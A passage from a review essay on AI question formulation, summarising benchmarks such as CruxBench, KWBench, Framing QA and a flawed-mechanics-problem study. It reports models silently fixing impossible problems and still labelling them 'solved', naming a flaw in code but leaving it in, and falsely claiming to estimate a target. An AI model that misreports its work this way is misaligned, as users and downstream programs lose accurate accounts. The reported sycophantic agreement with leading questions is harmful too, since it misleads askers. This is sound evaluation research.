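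The experts also thought extinction would be nearly twice as likely if AI cut many people off from services by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked why, since a warning like that might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that in another of its studies, a group with many of the same people expected warning events with deaths or heavy damage to lower their estimate of the risk. A "warning from AI" can therefore raise or lower estimates of the risk depending on how the question writer defines it, although with so few respondents the reversal may also be due to chance.

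The method also takes a lot of time and effort. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and the experts were happier to suggest questions than to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking for fewer events per interview and having language models do some of the work.

### Writing questions automatically

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and settles questions with almost no human help. It uses agents, which are language models that can search the web and act on what they find. The researchers started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, along with explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. For each text, an agent proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent added resolution criteria. Web search matters at this stage because models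 without it wrote questions such as whether a space mission would take place in 2025, when its organizers had already moved it to 2026.

This produced 14,073 questions. Other agents graded each one on whether it was ambiguous, whether an agent could settle it later, and whether more research and better judgment should improve the forecast. Keeping only the questions with top marks on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine. They covered subjects from central banking to hurricanes and resolved between October and December 2025.

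Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched for the answer to each question. If they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth answer. An expert forecaster checked 100 answers by hand and found four errors. The expert also judged that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, usually because the named source had not published the data. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions are invalid, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus, but it is probably not much worse.

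Agents had the most trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US government would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports and answered no, which was wrong. Although the absence of news is good evidence that nobody has attacked Greenland, it is weak evidence that a government database has no new entries.

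A valid question can still be uninformative. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions, accepting about 75%, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as flawed. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as a secondary quality because it depends on who is deciding, which makes sense for their purpose of comparing AI forecasters. One of their questions is whether an official report will put American corn stocks at or below 2.05 billion bushels. It is clear, skill helps to answer it, and a grain trader might pay for the answer, but it is of no use to Nadia. Her question about whether a firm will sign a contract has only a 2% chance of a yes. It would add little to a test of forecasters, since nearly everyone would correctly say "probably not", but for her it was the more valuable of the two cruxes.

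Bosse and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing informativeness. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller ones that should help to answer it. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score of Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the forecasts that used smaller questions did better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data. However, they also drew on more research, which GPT-5 did two days after the original work, so the improvement might have come from the additional effort or from later news rather than from the choice of smaller questions.

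### CruxBench

In September 2026, Dai and colleagues published CruxBench, a test of questions written by language models. Its targets come from the betting site Polymarket, where the price of a "yes" bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Of 108,101 markets on the site in March 2026, they kept 293. Besides the excluded topics, they removed questions about what somebody would say or tweet, markets that were open for less than 60 days or had little trading, and multiple versions of the same event. They also avoided periods when the price stayed within ten points of 0% or 100%, because traders largely agreed on the outcome by then.

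Each target had a randomly chosen period of up to 30 days. Without web search, a model received the target and up to ten news articles from before the period began, and had to write one crux that would resolve within the period. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched later news for the answer and the date it became known, and another model checked the date. People who reviewed a sample agreed with both the answer and the date in 92.6% of cases.

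To score the crux, Dai and colleagues compared the target's average price in the 24 hours before the answer, p, with its average in the 24 hours after, p′. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

This measure needs only the answer that came in, which is an advantage because nobody can observe what the price would have been after the opposite answer, or know how likely each answer was. But if prices are good estimates, the average of these scores over many cruxes approaches the average value of information. A crux that the resolver could not settle scored zero, so that models couldn't gain by being vague.

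Dai and colleagues also calculated two reference scores. The first is the average score a crux would get if its answer came at a random hour in the period. The second, a ceiling, is the score it would get if the answer came at the hour with the largest price change, which nobody could know in advance.

| Model | Average score (bits) | 95% interval | Cruxes that the resolver could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
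| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 93.9% |
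| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | |
| Hindsight ceiling | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | |

The last column supports the point about validity. The resolver could settle a slightly larger share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions than of Gemini 3.1 Pro's or GPT-5.4's, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score.

The best model scored only about 7% of the way from random timing to the ceiling. If a target is priced at 50%, a score of 0.016 bits corresponds to a price move of about seven percentage points, and 0.007 bits to about five. Actual moves averaged only 2.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.9 for random timing, so a few large moves must account for most of each score.

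Only the top three of the eight models beat random timing at the usual threshold for statistical significance. But with that many models, one or two could pass by luck. A standard correction for this would require a p-value below 0.00625. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would fail, and Claude Opus 4.6 might pass, since its p-value is somewhere below 0.01.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Dai and colleagues have no results for these models, because the events in CruxBench took place from September 2025 onward and a newer model may have learned about them in training. A live version of the benchmark, with targets that are still open, would avoid this problem, but they leave that to future work.

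### How wording changes a score

In October 2025, thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and one of the targets was whether any of them would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. On October 25, the authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to about 43%. With these rounded prices, the formula gives

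0.43 log₂(0.43/0.24) + 0.57 log₂(0.57/0.76) ≈ 0.125 bits.

Claude's crux scored 0.135 using the exact averages. DeepSeek's was nearly the same question but also required charges. Those came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, so it scored 0.002, about 60 times less.

Among pairs of cruxes with very similar wording, 24% resolved differently. When both cruxes in such a pair included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time.

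DeepSeek's question may not be worse. For someone who had not followed the news, learning that the police had charged a suspect would be at least as informative as learning that they had arrested one. The score measures what the answer adds for people who read everything that comes out before it. That is the right standard for a trader, who needs to know what to watch for next, but it is less suitable for a minister who looks at the subject once a month and wants one fact that sums it up.

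Another target was whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans, which was in a contract dispute with its label, ADOR, would perform again in 2025. On November 12, the group's return was announced, and the price rose sharply. GPT-5.4 had asked about an announcement of talks on restarting the group's activities and scored 0.502. Gemini 3.1 Pro had asked about a specific new activity, such as a music release or a live performance. None followed by the deadline, and Gemini scored 0.0007. The difference on this one target amounts to 0.0017 bits when averaged over 293 targets, which is most of the gap between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 in the table.

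### What else moves a price

Llama-3.3-70B also scored 0.502 on NewJeans, for asking whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. A yes is nearly worthless by itself, since the members could have stated that they would never perform again. Traders reacted to what the announcement said, but the model received full credit for asking whether there would be one. Dai and colleagues define the value of information so that it depends only on the answer to the crux, and the price change overstates that value in cases like this.

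Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news on the same day can also move a price. Using many targets helps with random disturbances, since they affect all the models and the random-timing score, but it doesn't help with a systematic advantage for questions about big announcements.

The method can also understate a crux's value. About 64% of the cruxes resolved as no because nothing had happened by the deadline. If a firm has until the end of the month to sign a contract, traders lose confidence a little each day. Most of the price drop happens before the final day, so the 48 hours around the deadline capture only the last part of it. A model therefore does better by asking about events that will probably happen on a definite day, even if learning that nothing happened by a deadline would be equally informative.

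Dai and colleagues made two checks that don't rely on price changes. In one, they gave three other models a crux and its answer, then asked them to forecast the target. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Across the eight models, higher CruxBench scores went with better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.65 for the Brier score. That is encouraging but not statistically significant, since with only eight models a correlation has to reach about 0.71.

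The other check compared the answers to the cruxes with what happened to the targets. When the target came true, 32.4% of cruxes had resolved as yes, compared with 29.5% when it did not, a difference that could be explained by chance. However, the comparison mixes cruxes where a yes makes the target more likely with cruxes where a yes makes it less likely. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether NewJeans would appeal against a court ruling, and a yes would have made a performance less likely. If half the cruxes pointed each way, the set could be highly informative and still show no difference.

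### Is writing good questions just general ability?

The CruxBench scores correlate at 0.90 with an index of general capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. They also correlate at 0.76 with the models' accuracy in forecasting the same targets, as measured by the Brier score. This fits Herbert Simon's view that finding problems is ordinary problem solving. If these correlations hold up, a separate test of question writing would add little to the tests that developers already run.

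With eight models, the 95% interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.53 to 0.98, so the link is probably real but may be much weaker than it looks. The link also depends on the choice of estimator. Dai and colleagues could instead have scored each crux by the fall in entropy, which has the same average in theory. By that measure, a price that drops from 90% to 50% after a scandal counts against the crux, because traders have become less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 still comes first, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from eighth place to fourth, ahead of GPT-5.4 in sixth. Dai and colleagues have good reason to prefer their main measure, which was less noisy in most of their simulations. Still, if the differences between the models were large, both measures should have put them in roughly the same order.

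Even a correlation of 0.90 would not show that the two abilities are the same. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data end in 2021, to some of the strongest of early 2026, and the newer ones are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 3 to 13 because both increase with age. One would have to compare children of the same age to find out whether shoe size and vocabulary are connected in any other way. Abdulla's much lower correlation between finding and solving problems comes mostly from studies of people who were far more alike than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.6.

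Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal CruxBench scores, so they offer the closest thing to a comparison between equally capable models. Gemini's cruxes were among the most useful to the other forecasters, while GPT-5.4's improved the Brier score only slightly. Dai and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes concerned public announcements or statements of intent, which can move prices without making the event much more likely. This suggests that equally capable models can differ in the kind of question they ask, although two models are far too few to establish this.

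Part of the correlation may also come from forecasting skill. A model scores well if it guesses which events will happen in the next 30 days, so a good forecaster has an advantage even if it is no better at judging which events matter. To separate the two skills, researchers could give every model the same list of upcoming events with fixed dates and ask which event would move the target's price most.

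The correlation also provides no evidence about whether more capable models would pick better targets. Governments may need help picking targets more than they need good cruxes, since senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, according to *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*.

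## Do models notice when they are given the wrong problem?

Every model that took CruxBench knew that its job was to write a question. At work, people more often ask a model for a plan, a report or some code, and the request may address the wrong problem. The person asking usually hasn't noticed this, so the model can help only if it has unprompted recognition, which means seeing what kind of problem a situation poses without being told or given a hint.

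Suppose Petra asks an AI assistant for the quickest route to a furniture shop. Her inbox, which the assistant can read, contains a notice that the shop closed for good last week. The assistant could go wrong in four ways:

- It reads the notice but doesn't connect it with the trip.
- It mentions that the shop has closed and gives her directions to it anyway.
- It sends her to a different branch without telling her.
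- Petra writes "The shop's still open, right?", and it agrees because she seems to expect a yes.

Researchers found versions of all four in 2026, and not all of them are failures to choose the right question.

### Why a hint spoils the test

If Petra had added "and check that the shop is still open", almost any assistant would have found the notice, but her request would then have tested only whether the assistant could follow an instruction. The cards in the Berlin wisdom test contain a similar hint.

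Maloo (2026) tried to avoid giving such help in *KWBench*, a benchmark of 223 professional tasks published in April. Of these, 185 come from real incidents, and Maloo adapted the other 38 from existing tests. Each task asks for an ordinary piece of work, such as an assessment for a steering committee, and 174 include files like memos, contracts and spreadsheets. The only general instruction is to be "thorough and specific". Every model could run code, so that weak arithmetic wouldn't look like a failure to understand the situation.

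Maloo had to revise the files to remove hints. An early version of one contract file described certain terms as "surprisingly loose", and a file about fraud already labeled each suspicious pattern as high or low confidence. Maloo replaced the description and the labels with raw data. A fact that stands alone on a line can also be a hint, so Maloo moved conspicuous facts into the surrounding text.

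The tasks still require the model to produce something, so they test whether it questions a problem it is given, not whether it would speak up unprompted.

### The offer that expires in 48 hours

In one task, a company receives an offer from a buyer who wants an answer within 48 hours. The buyer also wants 60 days of exclusivity, during which the company may not negotiate with anyone else. Models usually treat this as a valuation exercise. They forecast the company's future cash flows, convert them into today's money and compare the total with the price offered.

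Suppose the forecasts value the company at $40 million and the buyer offers $50 million. The usual analysis recommends accepting. The expert reading that accompanies the task starts from the buyer instead. The buyer presumably thinks the company is worth at least $50 million, so the offer is evidence of value that the forecasts may have missed. The deadline leaves the owners no time to find out what others would pay, and exclusivity means they can't threaten to go to another buyer. Asking what the buyer knows and who else might pay more is then more useful than asking whether the offer exceeds the forecast. The owners might ask for another two weeks before they agree to anything.

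Economists call an action that reveals private information a signal. Other tasks in KWBench involve advisers who profit from their own advice, rules that reward people for gaming them, or documents where the most important thing is what they leave out.

The expert reading could be wrong in a particular case. A buyer may set a short deadline because its loan is about to expire, and buyers sometimes overpay. But to meet one of the criteria for passing, an answer only has to recognize the offer as a signal about the buyer's valuation, and it could also mention these other explanations.

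### An all-or-nothing score

Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks one at a time. Five are mandatory, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. An answer that meets all five scores

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g is the share it meets of five criteria for depth, and i is the share it meets of five criteria for excellence. Maloo ran 16 models three times each and reported the best run. The table lists five of them.

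| Model | Tasks passed | Average score on passed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 84.1% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 20.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh setting) | 12.8% | 75.8% |

On 107 of the 223 tasks, every model failed. The failing answers still met about half of the optional criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6's met about 60% of the criteria for depth. They contained correct figures and relevant detail in a professional format, so a busy manager could easily mistake them for good work.

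GPT-5.4 passed fewer tasks on its xHigh setting, which makes it reason for longer. The extra reasoning may have gone into solving the problem as stated, though a single comparison is weak evidence for this.

The pass rates make models seem to miss the point more often than they did, because passing a task requires meeting all five conditions. A model that met each one 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 0.775⁵ = 28% of tasks. Some mandatory criteria also require more than recognizing the problem. In one task, a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, publishes an attack on a company. Models write a point-by-point rebuttal, which is a trap according to the expert notes because the short seller has prepared replies to it. An answer that avoided this trap but didn't propose something like a share buyback would score zero, even though it had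 recognized the problem.

### Who decides what the right problem is

Practitioners with experience of similar situations checked that each scenario was realistic and that the expert reasoning matched their own approach. At least three language models then drafted the criteria, and Maloo, who works at the company Clio AI, made the final selection. There are no results for human professionals, so readers can't tell whether a senior manager would pass 90% of the tasks or 40%. A company can attract attention with a test that the best models fail, which is a reason to want outsiders to check the criteria. They can do this using the tasks and expert notes, which Maloo has published.

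The choice of reading matters most where experienced people would disagree. In a task that all 16 models failed, a manager has to write the goals for an engineer's performance improvement plan. The engineer is technically strong but has driven colleagues away, and he once sued a former employer. According to the expert notes, the plan is really a document for a likely lawsuit, and "the goal isn't to fix him". Any goal that depends on colleagues' cooperation fails the gate, because the engineer could blame them if he missed it.

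The models treated the old lawsuit as background, which was probably an oversight. But a manager could see the legal risk and still think such a plan should give the engineer a real chance to work better with others. If she asked him to take part in code reviews, she would also score zero, and the test would be measuring whether she agrees with one view of management.

The April paper has no scores for models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both appear in later studies of narrower problems, where the right answer is easier to establish.

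### Knowing a concept and using it

Maloo reports that the models can explain signals and conflicts of interest correctly when asked directly. This suggests that they have the knowledge but don't apply it unprompted. However, they may be unable to apply it, just as a student who can define a signal may be unable to analyze an acquisition offer. Distinguishing these explanations requires giving the models the same task with and without a hint, which Maloo leaves for later work.

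Zhang and Coston published such a comparison in November 2026. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from records in which past decisions had altered the outcomes. In the child-welfare version, hotline staff had screened out some children and "screened in" the rest, whose families were then investigated and received services. In the prompt, the researchers requested a model that predicts which children will be reported again within six months, to inform future screening. The intended target is again the outcome without intervention, E[Y(0) | X].

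It can differ a great deal from what the records show. Suppose that 60% of children with several earlier reports would be reported again without help, but only 10% with help. If staff screened in nine out of ten of these children, the records show a rate of

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

Suppose also that staff screened out every child with no earlier reports, and that 20% of these children were reported again. Code that learns from all the records would rank them as the riskier group, although children with earlier reports would face three times the risk if they got no help.

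The simplest remedy is to train only on the cases in which staff did not intervene (T = 0), because under certain assumptions

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

One assumption is that, among children with the same recorded characteristics, staff decisions didn't depend on anything else that predicts how a child would do without help. Another is that staff screened out at least some children of every kind. Zhang and Coston also accepted two other standard methods.

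The prompt's description of the data mentions the services, so the models could have worked out the problem. Six older models and five newer ones answered each of seven versions of every prompt 30 times. One version had no hint. Another added context in plain language, including that screening "may have protective effects". The most detailed version specified the target, the assumption and the procedure. The table shows the share of replies whose code estimated the intended target.

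| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Context in plain language | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Context in plain language | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full guidance | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full guidance | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the newer models, a few plain sentences worked nearly as well as the full method. These models could write the right child-welfare code, but did so less than a quarter of the time without a hint. Some older models needed more help. GPT-5 nano never got the code right when given only the context, but always did when the prompt gave the target as a formula.

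The newer models also differed from one another. Without a hint, Claude Opus 5.5 got the child-welfare code right in 24 of 30 replies, Claude Fable 5.1 in seven, GPT-6 Sol in three, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. All five are strong models, so general ability probably doesn't explain such large differences, though the order might change on other tasks.

The high score in employment may partly reflect memory. The data come from a well-known study of job training, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had seen the literature about it, in which statisticians discuss this flaw. The low score in healthcare may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Hospitals had enrolled only about 0.9% of the patients in the special program whose effects the code was supposed to remove, so ignoring enrollment would barely change the predictions for most patients. The models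 also saw just ten sample rows, which probably included no enrolled patients.

Even in this study, the researchers chose what counted as the "right" problem. An employment office might want to find the people who would gain most from training, instead of those who would earn least without it. In healthcare, the recorded outcome is cost, so code that passed could still repeat the hospital algorithm's mistake. Another 44 replies, nearly all from GPT-5.6 Sol, were refusals to rank individual children, and many offered an analysis of overall rates instead. Zhang and Coston left these out of the scores because they contained no individual predictions to check. But whether an agency should rank families by risk at all is arguably the most important question about problem formulation here.

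### Naming the flaw and leaving it in

When the newer models wrote the wrong code in the child welfare setting, they had usually noticed the flaw. The next table sorts their replies to the prompt without a hint, 150 in each setting. The figures marked "about" come from rounded percentages.

| What the reply did | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the flaw and fixed it | 34 | 3 | about 100 |
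| Fixed it without naming it | 0 | 0 | about 17 |
| Named it and didn't fix it | 86 | 60 | 21 |
| Neither named nor fixed it | 30 | 87 | 12 |

GPT-6 Astra named the flaw in 28 of its 30 child-welfare replies and fixed it in none. Counts of how often replies named the flaw are less certain than counts based on their code. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the replies. In a check of 105 replies, it agreed with one of the researchers about the code 104 times and about whether the explanation named the flaw 95 times.

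There can be a reason to leave the flaw in. The task in the prompt is to predict whether a child will be reported again, which literally means the outcome in the records. Of the 86 child-welfare replies that named the flaw without fixing it, 63 included a warning that the code doesn't estimate the outcome without intervention. An analyst who reads the warning can ask for something else, but one who copies only the code gets the wrong model. Zhang and Coston cite evidence that analysts tend to accept the choices an AI makes for them.

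This is a failure of question choice, though a less serious one than missing the flaw. The model finds the more useful question but still answers the other one. Its warning lets the analyst choose between them, but only if she reads it and understands why it matters.

A hint can also lead a model to name the right target without writing code that estimates it. When the prompt added context, 8.1% of the older models' replies claimed to estimate the intended target although the code or its description was wrong, compared with 3.8% without a hint. One reply described ranking children by their risk "if a case were not screened in", but its code used training data from children whose cases were screened in as well as those whose cases were not. Among the newer models, such claims almost disappeared once the prompt included context, appearing in two of 1,350 replies.

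In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) found the same behavior in October, on problems with indisputable flaws. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version in each pair has a solution, and the other changes a single fact so that the situation can't exist. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows that end moving 2.84 mm down. They confirmed every flaw by two independent methods of calculation. Their prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, and each reply had to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

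Of the 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven. It stated the flaw in eight of the 23 it did not reject, but in five of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation, such as the state of a beam under a load that would already have made it collapse. Claude Sonnet 5 often ran the right check but drew the wrong conclusion. In the beam problem, it took the gauge reading as proof that the end of the beam had stayed down.

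Models that solve more problems also tend to reject more flawed ones, with a correlation of 0.70 across the 14 models. But there are large exceptions. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems, four times as many as Claude Opus 4.8. This is some evidence that checking a problem and solving it are separate skills. Rejection is only a small part of problem formulation, though, because a model can reject the beam problem by finding a contradiction in the question, without having to think of a better one.

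### Answering a different problem without saying so

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, missed 12 of their 90 flawed problems, though all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model corrected the problem, most often by ignoring the gauge, solved the corrected version, and then reported the original as "solved". AI raters judged whether the replies stated the flaw, and no human expert has checked those judgments. Yang and Wang did confirm from the numbers which problem each reply had solved.

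This is more serious when a program uses the answer than when an engineer reads the whole reply. The engineer learns that the gauge reading can't be right and also gets a useful calculation, but a program that reads only the status gets numbers for a problem that nobody set. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program that also read the model's formal answer would still have missed it.

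The two available statuses may partly explain why models failed to reject some flawed problems. A model that has just solved a sensible version of the problem has some reason not to write "cannot solve". In a second round, Yang and Wang replaced that status with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Rejections rose from 12 to 30 for Claude Opus 5 and from 9 to 30 for Claude Opus 4.8. But a model could infer from the word "flawed" that some problems have defects. Yang and Wang think the word may have prompted checking as well as more accurate reporting.

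The new format also lowered scores on the valid problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19, down from 24, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29. The results are also not very stable. With the original format, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day later. The company may have changed the model in between, or the model's results may vary more between runs than the first three suggested.

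Silent corrections also occurred in Zhang and Coston's study. In employment, about 17 replies used the right method without explaining the flaw it was meant to fix. More often, replies left out the assumptions behind the method. When the prompt told the newer models to train only on people who had received no intervention, all 450 replies did so, but only 95 named any assumption that makes this valid. Suppose hotline staff screened in the children whose callers sounded most frightened, and the records don't mention how callers sounded. The children they screened out would be safer than the data suggest, and a risk model trained on those children would underestimate the risk to everyone else. An analyst who doesn't know about the assumption has no reason to ask how staff made their decisions.

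A model that silently corrects a problem has usually chosen a better question than the one it received, but it should have disclosed the change. It would still get full marks on a test that measured only question choice. The person who asked may also have wanted an answer to the original question. For example, an engineer may trust the gauge and doubt the description of the bed, in which case the model was wrong to discard the gauge reading.

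### Following the asker's slant

A question can also push a model toward an answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 756 situations from law, medicine, finance and household robotics. In one, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and doesn't know which office to name in the claim. The correct legal category is "courts". The researchers asked "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" and variants such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" They also added facts from the case that seemed to favor one answer. The situation and its correct category stayed the same, but in their example a model answered yes to both of the first two questions.

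The researchers tested nine models that anyone can download, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the question named the right option, and was 48–62% when it named a wrong one. Naming a wrong option in the question did more harm than adding a misleading fact. When the researchers added a misleading fact to an otherwise neutral question, every model still scored at least 67%. When the question named a wrong option, with no added fact, none scored above 61%.

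Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any situation correctly. But each situation has about 63 versions, so even a model that was right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get them all right in only 4% of situations. The models were also poor at yes-or-no questions overall, averaging between 52% and 61%, when guessing would give about 50%. Some of the wording is awkward for people too, since "yes" and "no" can both be confusing replies to a negative question. And the models had to answer without reasoning first. The study therefore shows that small and medium-sized models follow leading questions, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would.

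When a model follows this kind of slant, it fails to answer a question consistently. That has little to do with choosing a question, because the customer's problem belongs to the same category however the question is phrased, and the model only has to recognize that category.

The asker's slant can determine which problem a model works on. In one KWBench task, a company starts rewarding people for finding bugs in its software, and the number found rises by 316%. Every model praised the result. None noticed that in 67% of cases the person who found the bug had also written the faulty code, which suggests that the company is paying people to create bugs. Maloo counts 19 tasks that all the models failed in a similar way: they were helpful and cooperative when somebody's interests gave them reason to be suspicious. Training that rewards agreeable answers may be the cause, but Maloo hasn't tested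 this. A model could ignore every leading question in FramingQA and still praise the bug program, because the figures alone make it look like a success.

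## Can models choose research questions?

In every test so far, the model received a task to carry out or a target question to ask about. A scientist with a new laboratory, as the biochemist Hans Krebs once was, receives neither and has to decide what to work on. Doing this well takes research taste, the skill of judging which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile.

### Who poses the problems now

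Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, review recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data. They distinguish three levels of AI involvement in formulating a problem:

- Human-formulated: people give the AI a theorem, conjecture or construction that is precise enough for it to start looking for a solution.
- AI-refined: people supply a field, an aim or a first question, and the AI proposes a subproblem or reformulation that changes the direction of the research.
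- AI-originated: people give only broad guidance about the field. The AI identifies a question and explains why it is new and important before anyone selects it for study.

Restating somebody's problem, producing a close variant or adding a reason for it afterwards does not count as originating one.

Humans formulated the problems behind all 24 results in Tian and Narayanan's table. In one case, GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample to a conjecture that researchers had posed about ten years earlier. The models sometimes sharpened intermediate questions, but Tian and Narayanan found no evidence that any model had originated a research problem. They chose the cases as illustrations, and they point out that an author might not want to admit that an AI came up with the question. A well-known conjecture is also an obvious problem to give a model. So the table is better evidence of how researchers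 use AI than of what AI could do.

The largest collection of AI mathematics fits the same pattern. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Tian and Narayanan classify two of the manuscripts, both as human-formulated. The other 720 are probably human-formulated too, since OpenAI supplied the problems, though the model may have refined some of them.

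A mathematician who has time for three problems must guess which are important and within reach, but OpenAI could submit a list of 4,000 and see which ones the model solved. Being able to try so many makes it less important to choose well among known problems, though somebody still had to pose each one. Tian and Narayanan suggest that credit for formulating problems may become more prominent as results become easier to produce.

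### Agents that pick their own topic

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes agents that chose their own research questions. The instructions set the area of research in a sentence or two, and the agent then wrote candidate questions, selected one, did the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. After revising the instructions over 13 development runs, Fujimura reported five consecutive runs without leaving any out. All five ended in a finished paper with no research advice from a person, and together they produced 77 candidate questions.

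The development runs suggest that the topics depended heavily on the wording of the instructions:

| What the instructions said about the area | What the candidate questions were about | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | AI behavior or research practice (16 of 19) | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
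| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Document retrieval |
| Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water |

The agents in the last row and in the five reported runs favored topics with public data, but their instructions had directed them to such topics. Fujimura also changed the model and other parts of the instructions between some runs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one sentence, although the last two rows used the same model.

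Other influences were less deliberate. In one run, 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had placed similar limits on the run, and the agent seems to have taken these topics from its own working conditions. Two runs with nearly the same instructions produced seven matching pairs of candidates, although neither agent could see the other's work. Claude Opus 5.5, working from Japanese instructions, based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, while GPT-6.1 Sol, also instructed in Japanese, based none of its candidates on Japanese sources.

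The questions in the five reported runs look AI-originated by Tian and Narayanan's definition. The agent rated each candidate's novelty and impact, with reasons, before it selected one. But Fujimura had instructed the agent, in a procedure of about 2,400 words, to list at least six new technologies, work out what each makes possible, and look for people outside computer science who could now make a judgment they couldn't make before. Csikszentmihalyi complained that BACON's programmers had done the finding for it. His complaint partly applies here, because Fujimura decided where and how to search but didn't pick the question.

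AI reviewers rated the five papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop. These ratings are weak evidence that the questions were worth asking, because a reviewer of a finished paper mostly judges how well the agent answered its question.

### Checking questions against later papers

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, proposes a test that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of how promising a question sounds. Investors test a trading rule on old prices, and Mao tests questions on old literature in a similar way:

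1. Choose a cutoff date, preferably at least four years ago.
2. Have a person or program write questions using only papers from before the cutoff.
3. Freeze the questions, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing later papers.
4. Collect papers from a fixed period after the cutoff, and store them separately.
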